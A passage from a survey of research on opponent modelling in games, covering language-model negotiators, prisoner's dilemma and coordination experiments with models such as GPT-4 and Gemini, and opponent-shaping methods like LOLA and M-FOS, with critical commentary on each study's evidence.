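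RHM combines reflection with an explicit opponent model, and its baselines nearly separate the two, since Reflexion has reflection without an explicit opponent model and Hypothetical Minds has an explicit opponent model without reflection. But RHM also adds a step for changing strategy and makes more calls to GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show which addition mattered. Liu, Zhang and Wen argue that Hypothetical Minds often predicted well in rock-paper-scissors but failed to act on its predictions, though they report rewards, not the accuracy of those predictions. Their proof that RHM converges to a best response assumes an opponent that chooses its moves with fixed probabilities, which excludes tit-for-tat.

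### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

In a negotiation, an agent can use an opponent model to try out a message before sending it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, did this in repeated bargaining over a price. The seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, and neither knows the other's figure. At a price of 50, the buyer gains 13 and the seller 7. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get 0.

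Models given a record of past deals mostly did not improve at bargaining. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times, with instructions to reflect on earlier results. In most of the 49 pairings of negotiating styles, the average reward in the last five negotiations was close to that in the first five.

The new method adapts fictitious play to conversation. Before each message, the agent goes through these steps:

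1. A separate language model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and takes on its role.
2. The agent devises five different strategies and writes a message for each.
3. For each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

The real negotiation is then added to the record used for the next one. The simulating model is prompted to assume the reaction best for the agent when it is uncertain how the opponent would react. This encourages exploration, because if the simulated seller accepts a very low price, the buyer will offer that price to the real seller and see the response.

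Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the error in the simulated reward is at most the sum of the opponent model's errors at each of the opponent's remaining turns. An error of 0.05 at each of five turns could shift the estimate by up to 0.25. The strategy that looks best in simulation could then be up to 0.5 worse than the true best, since the method might overrate one strategy and underrate the other. In long negotiations, this guarantee is therefore useful only if the opponent model is very accurate.

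The next table shows the gain in reward over the same language model without extra steps, first as buyer and then as seller. The opponent was always Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | +2.0, −1.5 | −0.4, +11.2 | – |
| Judges several messages without simulation | +0.7, +2.1 | +4.1, +18.1 | −1.8, +10.6 |
| Simulates everything within one answer | 0.0, +1.4 | +2.6, +11.1 | +0.3, +5.3 |
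| Separate simulation, but no planned variety in messages | −1.2, +2.8 | +1.6, +11.6 | −1.8, −1.3 |
| Full method | +3.0, +2.8 | +10.0, +18.5 | +4.8, +14.7 |

The second row is the most useful comparison for the opponent model, because the judging model also receives the history but doesn't simulate the opponent's replies. Simulation clearly helped Qwen3 and Llama as buyers but added almost nothing for Qwen3 as seller.

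Variety in the messages mattered at least as much. Without the instruction to devise different strategies, the simulation lost most of its benefit, and Llama as seller did slightly worse than with no method. An opponent model can only rank the messages it receives, so it helps little if they are all alike. Part of the full method's gain therefore comes from a better prompt for generating messages.

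It also uses far more computation. With Gemini, four candidate messages took about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model and raised the reward by 12.1. Ten candidates took about 29 times as many tokens and raised it by 12.7. The results for longer reasoning and single-answer simulation show that extra text alone didn't produce the full gain, but Liu, Wang and colleagues did not give those methods the same number of tokens.

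Two further tests support the opponent model itself. In the first, the researchers played out the candidate messages against the real opponent. The simulation had picked the message that did best more often as the history grew. In the second, the seller's cost changed before every negotiation and the method still kept its advantage, so the buyer wasn't just remembering a price that had worked.

### Checking inferred preferences against the true ones

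In negotiations over several issues, an opponent model can estimate what the other side values, and an experimenter who programmed the other side can check the answer. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, did this with eight language models. A negotiator's value for a deal o is

U(o) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(o),

where Wᵢ is the importance of issue i and Vᵢ(o) is how much the negotiator likes what the deal offers on that issue. In a holiday negotiation, for example, the issues might be the destination and the accommodation. The language model sees only one side's offers and must estimate every weight and value.

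A simple counting method called Frequentist does the same job. If an opponent's next offer keeps Paris but swaps the hotel for a hostel, the method raises the weight of the destination. It raises weights more for early offers than for late ones, because negotiators tend to concede as the deadline approaches. A second method, Scientist, compares groups of offers instead of single ones.

Four scripted negotiators produced 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds each. Kuru and colleagues ranked all possible deals by estimated value and by true value, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

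| Domain | Best language model | Frequentist | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Holiday | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Island | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally beat the older methods, but the table shows the best of eight language models in each domain. Frequentist averages 0.78 across all five domains, and no single language model averages above 0.76. The language models are better at estimating the size of the values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for Frequentist.

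The prompt also told the models that early offers reflect true ideals and that issues that change frequently matter less. The counting methods rest on the same assumptions, so the test shows that language models can apply these assumptions to a short record, but not that they would have thought of them unprompted. Nobody used the estimates to negotiate, so the results do not show whether a more accurate opponent model would have led to better deals.

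### Does better prediction explain the wins?

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both prediction error and win rate as parts are added to an agent. In its game, players choose numbers from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. After each round, GPT-4o suggests how the opponent reasoned from what it saw to the number it chose. The agent records the recurring suggestions in a diagram, then follows the diagram to predict the opponent's next choice. If the prediction is right, the agent saves the reasoning as an example for later.

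| Agent | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed diagram from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate reasoning steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely suggested steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With saved examples | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The win rate rose most in a case where error fell only slightly, and it rose modestly in the case where error fell most. Better prediction could still explain the largest rise, because only the closest number wins and a small improvement can decide many rounds. But the intermediate steps may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in some way the error doesn't measure.

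Cao and colleagues then gave the finished diagram and examples to a much weaker model, Llama 3 8B, and its win rate against the same opponent rose from 0.07 to 0.31. Llama didn't have to infer anything about the opponent, so the stored material clearly helped. Some of the benefit may come from GPT-4o's general reasoning about the game, which would help against any opponent. Giving Llama material about a different opponent would test this.

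### Swapping and removing the opponent model

*PillagerBench* (2025) includes such a swap. Its agents compete in teams in the video game Minecraft, and after each episode a language model summarises the other team's tactics from that team's chat messages. After five episodes against one scripted team, the agents played a sixth against either the same team or a different one. They won 47% of the time against the same team and 38% otherwise. Every scripted team appeared in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap, which indicates that the agents had learned something specific to their opponent.

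Yet removing the opponent model barely changed the overall win rate, which fell from 46% to 45%. The agents also keep their earlier tactics, which may already contain what they have learned about the other team. Repeating the swap without the opponent model would show whether the written summary contributed to the adaptation.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that chooses its offers with conventional formulas and uses a language model only to write the accompanying messages, so extra language model reasoning cannot explain the result. Arnold replaced the agent's estimates of the opponent with fixed values and replayed the same simulated games, 400 against each of 11 scripted opponents. The average score hardly changed in bargaining (0.238 with the estimates, 0.234 without) or negotiation (−0.251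 with, −0.262 without). In persuasion games, where a seller recommends products of hidden quality, the agent scored higher without the estimates (0.312) than with them (0.269).

One reason is that a bad estimate can be costly. In bargaining, the agent estimates how patient its opponent is, as a number δ between 0 and 1 that states what share of its value a payoff keeps if it arrives one round later. If the agent's own patience is 0.9, the formula gives it a share of

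(1 − δ) / (1 − 0.9δ).

A single odd offer once moved the estimate of δ from 0.819 to 0.92, which would cut this share from 69% to 47%. Arnold then limited how far one offer could move the estimate.

The loss in persuasion depends on which opponents the agent plays. As a buyer, an earlier version of the agent occasionally bought again from sellers it distrusted. In 102 live games, only 4.2% of these purchases were of high quality, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers. Arnold therefore kept the more suspicious version, even though it scored lower on average against the scripted opponents.

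Experiments can also compare the benefit of knowing the opponent's strategy with that of more computation. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play newly generated card games against fixed programs. Telling a model the program's strategy raised its result by about 0.7 chips per game, in a tournament where 3.3 chips separated the best model from the worst. A larger reasoning budget helped in all four model families, but the effect was statistically clear in only one. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones. The 0.7-chip gain therefore measures the benefit of having a correct opponent model, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could learn one through repeated play.

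## Cooperation and coordination with a partner that responds

In rock-paper-scissors, a correct forecast of the opponent's next move tells a player what to play. In the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't help the player choose, because defection scores higher in that round whichever move the partner makes. The player needs to know how its own move will affect the partner's later moves, an effect that policy regret includes but external regret does not. With the usual payoffs, switching from mutual cooperation to constant defection gains 2 points per round if the partner never reacts. Against grim trigger, it gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round.

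Coordination games have several equilibria. If two players score only when they choose the same option, each option is the best response to itself. A player can't predict from the payoffs alone which option its partner will settle on, so it has to watch what the partner does.

High scores in these games are weak evidence of opponent modelling. Tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament without predicting its opponents' moves.

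Still, influence over a partner may encourage an agent to model it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained simple neural networks to work with varied partners in a cooking game. The networks had no built-in mechanism for modelling others, but when they could influence their partners by controlling who did which task, their hidden states came to represent how good each partner was at its tasks.

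### GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known early results come from Akata and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all now mainly of historical interest. The models played 1,224 ten-round games from six families of two-player, two-option games. The researchers divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest in every family, with 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family but only 0.798 in the family that contains the battle of the sexes, a coordination game.

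In a closer look at the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0. GPT-4 also played three simple programs:

| Partner | GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Most it could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 80 | 100 |
| Always defects | Cooperates once, then defects | 45 | 50 |
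| Defects once, then cooperates | Cooperates once, then defects | 90 | 95 |

Grim trigger would have produced exactly the same results as GPT-4. Akata and colleagues stress that GPT-4 never forgave the partner that defected once. But this partner cooperates from round 2 whatever GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 earns 10 points per round by defecting instead of 8 by cooperating. GPT-4's largest loss was against the unconditional cooperator, which it never tested by defecting.

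GPT-4 changed its play when the prompt described the partner. When it was told that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which is the best response. In the earlier version of Akata and colleagues' paper, it resumed cooperation in round 3 when it was told that the partner sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 could therefore act on a description of its partner, but neither test required it to infer one from the partner's moves.

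### Taking turns in the battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to go out together but prefer different events. If both choose football, the focal agent earns 10 and its partner 7. If both choose ballet, the focal agent earns 7 and its partner 10. If they choose differently, both earn 0. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a program that alternates between football and ballet, starting with football.

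| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's choice | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | |
| Points, GPT-4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Points, GPT-4 predicting first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 71 |
| Points, perfect alternation | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 85 |

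GPT-4 chose football every time and missed 35 of the 85 available points. To find out why, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It correctly predicted the alternation between football and ballet from round 3 when it only observed a game between two others, and from round 5 when it was a player. So it missed 14 points in rounds 2 and 4, before it could predict the alternation as a player, and 21 points in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could predict ballet but chose football anyway.

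Asking for the prediction first, as social chain-of-thought does, recovered exactly those 21 points. The predictions came from separate runs with an extra question, so they don't show that GPT-4 had a correct prediction in the original games and ignored it. It may not have made one, since it had to answer with a single token and couldn't write out a prediction first.

Changing the option names, the payoffs or the cover story did not make GPT-4 alternate. Insisting on football can be sensible with a partner that learns, because the partner might give in and GPT-4 would then earn 10 points in every round. Insisting could not work here because the program's moves did not depend on GPT-4's.

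Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without social chain-of-thought. When GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own, people coordinated with it more often in the battle of the sexes and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change. This fits the difference between the games, since the best reply depends on the other player's next move only in the battle of the sexes. But the reported scores are the people's own, which would also rise if GPT-4 gave in more often.

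Reasoning before a move does not always help players coordinate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models coordinated well in almost all cases when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, one of the two players began to stick to its own preferred option, and coordination got worse. Among the 25 newer models that Affonso tested, coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. These rates cover six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to differ.

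### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic programs. Each match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models this probability, the payoffs and up to 20 past moves, and asked for a written reason before each move.

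The chance of ending determines whether cooperation pays. The next table shows expected totals against grim trigger, ignoring the 30-round limit:

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Most tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 players. In each of five phases, every copy played every other. If a type of player had N copies and scored F points per move, compared with an average of F̄ across types, its number of copies in the next phase was

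N × (F / F̄)²,

rounded to a whole number and adjusted to keep the total constant. The "basic" models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" ones GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and began with four copies of each player.

| Tournament | Final copies, Gemini | Final copies, OpenAI | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift, 6 |
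| Basic, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat, 3 |
| Advanced, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program, 7 |
| Advanced, 25% | 2 | 2 | No change |
| Advanced, 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini, 16 |
| Advanced, 10%, random player always present | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program and generous tit-for-tat, 4 each |
| Three language models, 10% | 6 | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian program, 6 each |

The Bayesian program has an explicit opponent model. It updates the probabilities of four opponent types (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect) and plays the best response to the most likely one. It did well in long matches. However, win-stay lose-shift, which has no opponent model, won a tournament with equally long matches. It repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches.

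Payne and Alloui-Cros take the unchanged population in the advanced 25% tournament as a sign of a balanced ecosystem. Rounding can explain much of this stability. A player with two copies keeps both as long as its score is between about 87% and 112% of the average, so even clear differences in skill can leave the population unchanged. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and chance determined how long each match lasted.

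When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini's switch to defection as strategic reasoning. The switch shows that Gemini took the stated chance of ending into account, but it shows little about whether Gemini modelled its opponents, because matches averaged only 1.3 rounds and about three quarters of all moves were made before the partner had done anything.

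The researchers also calculated how often each player cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. These are the figures from the tournament with three language models:

| Player | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
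| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Bayesian program | 99.6% | 3.6% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles strategic fingerprints. Each looks like a *memory-one rule*, a strategy that depends only on the outcome of the last round. The Bayesian program's profile does too, even though that program tracks its opponent over the whole match. The four averages therefore cannot show whether a player has an opponent model.

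Gemini also cooperated more in this tournament (92.5% of moves) than in the other 10% tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons. But any player that almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation will cooperate more when its partners do.

### Changing the partner mid-game

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested how language models respond to a change of partner as part of a larger prisoner's dilemma study. The models first played against 240 classical strategies in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Singh et al. conclude that the models did as well as the best classical strategies or better, based partly on the steady growth in the models' wins and lead in points.

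Wins are a poor measure in this game. Counting them would rank constant defection, which never scores less than its partner, above tit-for-tat, which never scores more than its partner but won Axelrod's tournament.

In the switch test, the opponent changed from one classical strategy to another in the middle of a game, for example from a cooperative one to a defecting one. The researchers compared their best-performing model with ten people, who received no details about their opponents' strategies. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the highest average payoff possible at the reported cooperation rate, since a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5.

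| Player and partner | Rounds to recover | Cooperation | Reported payoff | Highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed strategy | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
| Model, fixed strategy | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| People, one switch | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Model, one switch | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |

If the four reported payoffs cover the same rounds as the cooperation rates, all of them are higher than the rules allow. According to the introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people, and according to the conclusion, people cooperated more in the long run, but the table shows the opposite of both. The finding that the model needed 3.7 rounds to adapt and people needed 5.4 is therefore unreliable, even apart from the small number of people.

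The meaning of "recover" is also unclear. In the paper's graphs, recovery is a return to the earlier level of cooperation, but returning to cooperation is a mistake if the new partner always defects. A quick response doesn't require an opponent model. Tit-for-tat responds one round after a partner starts defecting, faster than either the language model or the people.

### The rules that five models follow

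In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what they would do after each possible outcome. The prompt gave the payoffs, named the options L and R, and described only the previous round. They asked each question, including one about the first move, 50 times.

| Model | Closest known rule | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
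| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Defects only after being exploited |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay lose-shift, with some randomness | Cooperates in 41 of 50 first moves and 21 of 50 cases after mutual defection |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | Cooperates only in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver | Cooperates in 27 of 50 cases after exploiting the partner |
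| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperates in 13 of 50 cases after being exploited |

This method shows what a model would do in situations that rarely occur in its own games, and Pal and colleagues could calculate how well each rule would perform against any opponent. In an infinitely long game, all five rules were equilibrium strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's rules were still equilibrium strategies.

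The researchers then held 15 tournaments between the rules, varying the payoffs, the chance of the game ending and the prompts. Claude's rule won 12 of them, or 11 when the rules did not play copies of themselves. It did this with no information about the partner beyond the last round.

The models did not adjust consistently to changes in the game. When the stated chance of the game ending rose from 1% to 50%, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory predicts, but Claude and Llama did not change. Adding one sentence to the prompt often had a larger effect. For example, all five models switched to constant or nearly constant defection when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible.

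One version of the questions described two past rounds. When the more recent round had ended in mutual cooperation, only Claude took the earlier one into account, defecting if its partner had exploited it then. Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another for exactly ten rounds, with the full history visible. All the models cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 always defected in the last. Because all the partners behaved alike until the last round, these games could not show whether the models would adapt to partners that behaved differently.

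Last-round play varies widely among newer models too. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 but never in round 10. Gemini's sudden change rules out a pure memory-one rule, but a player could make that change using only the round number.

Affonso also measured how often models cooperated right after a partner cooperated or defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, and Gemini 3 Flash 83.6% and 0.3%. He compares Claude to tit-for-tat and Gemini to grim trigger because Gemini cooperated even less often after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. The two rules differ only once a partner has defected and then returned to cooperation, and these averages don't separate that case from the others.

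Affonso reports that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14.3% of cases after its partner cooperated and in 22.2% after its partner defected. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso used longer histories, more random sampling and ten different games, any of which could explain the difference. Treating either result as a fixed trait of the model would therefore be risky.

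Even the language of the prompt affects play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) sorted models' play into known rules and found constant defection most often in Arabic, while win-stay lose-shift was more common with English and Chinese prompts. A difference in play between two games is therefore evidence that the model adapted to its partner only if the prompts are otherwise the same.

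### Same last round, different partner

A memory-one rule could have produced most of these results, including GPT-4's scores in the prisoner's dilemma and quick responses to a new partner. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) provides a helpful check by comparing a model's moves with those that fixed rules would have produced against the same opponent. A match doesn't prove that the model follows the rule, but it shows that the rule is enough to produce the result.

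To rule out memory-one play, an experimenter needs two partners that call for different moves after the same last round. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are such a pair. Suppose both players have been cooperating and the partner defects once by accident, earning 5. Tit-for-tat then returns to cooperation because the agent had cooperated. Win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting, because defection paid, until the agent defects too. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent earns the following over the next three rounds if it then restores cooperation as quickly as possible:

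| Agent's first move after the accident | Against tit-for-tat | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 9 | 4 |
| Defects | 8 | 7 |

The agent can't distinguish the partners before the first accident. If it remembers how its partner behaved after that accident, it can choose correctly after the second one. A memory-one rule can't do this because it uses only the last round, which is the same with either partner.

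Akata and colleagues' battle of the sexes experiment happens to include a comparison of this kind. With social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 switched to ballet in round 2 against a program that always chose ballet, and stayed with it. Against the alternating program, it chose football in round 7. Both players had chosen ballet in round 6 of both games, so GPT-4's different choices in round 7 must come from earlier rounds. A player that copied its partner's move from two rounds ago would also choose correctly in both games, so this is evidence that GPT-4 adapted to a particular partner, but not that it reasoned about the partner's beliefs.

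Similar evidence is harder to find in the prisoner's dilemma. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 79% of moves against win-stay lose-shift and 70% against grim trigger. But a fixed rule that occasionally defects would also cooperate less with grim trigger, because grim trigger never cooperates again after its opponent defects.

Some responses to a partner are clearly not based on payoffs. In the harmony game, cooperation gives a higher payoff than defection whatever the partner does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models without a reasoning stage often defected in this game, and that their play varied with the partner's strategy, reputation and displayed emotions. These models mostly cooperated with generous partners, probably by matching their behaviour. Reasoning models at normal settings adapted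 less to the partner and played better, cooperating in every round with every partner.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) comes closer to testing whether inferring a partner's strategy helps. Its agent, PS-BR, infers that strategy and compares how different plans would play out. When the prompt named a cooperative pattern to aim for, PS-BR followed it almost perfectly in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. The two simpler agents failed to maintain the pattern, though they had often reached some equilibrium in an earlier test. These results are compatible because constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. PS-BR's success shows that inference and planning are valuable together, but not how much each contributes.

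### Written reasons as evidence

The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments wrote almost 32,000 reasons for their moves. A Google model and an Anthropic model each classified the same tenth of these by whether they showed opponent modelling. The Google model found it in 73.0% and the Anthropic model in 85.5%. They agreed on 86.6% of the sample, but they would have agreed on about 66% by chance because both found opponent modelling so often.

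The Google and Anthropic models disagreed mainly about what counts as opponent modelling. The Google model counted a reason only if it included a hypothesis about the opponent, such as that it was playing tit-for-tat. The Anthropic model also counted reasons that only responded to the opponent's moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated. By that standard, a tit-for-tat program that explained its moves would be modelling its opponent.

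Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons models write for their moves help determine those moves. Among other evidence, they report that OpenAI's models retaliated after a defection in 76.2% of cases where the written reason modelled the opponent, and never where it didn't. But a model can hardly explain retaliation without mentioning what the opponent did, so this link could arise even if the written reason had no effect on the move.

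Mistakes in the reasons are more persuasive evidence that the reasons influence the moves. An OpenAI model cooperated after writing that both players had always done so, although its partner had just defected. Gemini, which almost never cooperated in that tournament, did so after overestimating the length of a match with a 75% chance of ending. Both moves fit the mistaken reasons better than the actual situation. Because the models wrote each reason before the move, the text could have influenced the choice. Still, these are a few selected cases, and a tendency to cooperate could have produced both the text and the move.

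A correct description of the opponent may also be irrelevant to the move. Gemini once correctly described its partner as alternating between cooperation and defection and predicted a defection next, which is good evidence that it had found the pattern. But it also wrote that defecting was better even if the prediction was wrong, so its move is no evidence that it used the prediction.

Explicit reasoning about influence does not guarantee good play either. In the harmony game, Claude 4.6 at its lowest reasoning effort wrote that its choices had "completely failed to influence" the partner, then switched to defection, which could only lower its own payoff in that round.

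An experimenter could test whether a model's written reason affects its move by changing the reason before the model chooses. For example, the experimenter could replace "this player copies my last move" with "this player always cooperates" and leave the history unchanged. If the model then defected more often, its description of the partner would be affecting its play. Payne and Alloui-Cros only compared the reasons and moves that the models produced on their own.

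## Influencing how an opponent learns

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger react to the other player, but their rules never change. A learning opponent may follow a different rule in round 500 than in round 5, and it learns partly from the focal agent's moves. *Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on how a learning opponent will behave later.

An agent that only predicts estimates the opponent's next action. An agent looking for a best response usually takes the opponent's current strategy as given, while a shaping agent tries to influence which strategy the opponent ends up with. These approaches differ partly in time scale, because a learning rule, like a strategy, maps the history of play to actions. Perfect shaping is therefore a best response to the learning rule over the whole match.

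### A worse action that earns more

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, illustrate shaping with a small game. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns 1 point more with Down than with Up, whatever the column player does. A row player that predicts the next move and plays the best reply therefore always chooses Down, however good its predictions are. A column player that learns this will settle on Left, which earns it 1 instead of 0, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player always chooses Up instead, the column player learns to play Right, and the row player gets 3 per round.

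The row player can do even better if its opponent uses fictitious play. When Up makes up a share p of past rounds, the column player expects 1 − p from Left and 2p from Right, so it chooses Right once p exceeds one third. A row player that keeps p just above one third earns almost 3.67 per round. The column player then earns about 0.67, compared with 1 when the row player always chooses Down and 2 when it always chooses Up.

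Teaching an opponent can conflict with learning about it. One program in Powers and Shoham's tournament, Godfather, aims for an outcome that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, and punishes the opponent until it plays the action that outcome requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather did better than Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, which spends some rounds exploring and gives up on an opponent sooner. The same persistence hurt Godfather's results in games where it needed to adapt to the other player.

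### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced shaping to modern reinforcement learning with a method called *LOLA*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters that determine how the agent and its opponent play, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner, which the literature calls a naive learner, updates its parameters by

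θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁.

The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. This rule treats the opponent as fixed. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise its payoff after that step. This adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the opponent's parameters would benefit the agent. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's parameters affect the opponent's next learning step.

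The matrix game shows what the extra term does. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Right. The payoffs are then

V₁ = 2 + 2q − p and V₂ = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The ordinary learner's gradient is −1 everywhere, so it lowers p until it always plays Down. For LOLA, ∇₂V₁ is 2 and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 3, so the update is δ(−1 + 6η). LOLA therefore moves towards Up if η is greater than 1/6. With a smaller η, one step by the opponent raises LOLA's payoff too little to make up for the immediate loss from playing Up, and LOLA doesn't account for later steps.

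An earlier method also predicted the opponent's next learning step, but only to find the best response to it. In the matrix game, that method would still lead to Down.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99, while two LOLA agents mostly learned to play like tit-for-tat and averaged −1.04.

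LOLA normally needs direct access to the opponent's parameters. In one version, the agent instead estimates them from the opponent's recent moves, so shaping depends on an explicit opponent model. The researchers compared the two versions in the Coin Game. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had the true parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates.

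LOLA also has to assume how the opponent learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumed learning rate may differ from the real one, and that when two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that calculates how the agent's actions will change the opponent's beliefs, rather than the opponent's parameters. Depending on its reward, the agent either pushes those beliefs towards cooperation or hides information from the opponent.

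### Shaping over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method for influencing how an opponent learns without calculating the opponent's learning step. M-FOS treats each episode of play as one step in a larger game. After each episode, the opponent updates its strategy and M-FOS chooses its own strategy for the next episode. Its reward is the total payoff over 100 episodes, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find, by trial and error, strategies that lose points in early episodes but gain more later.

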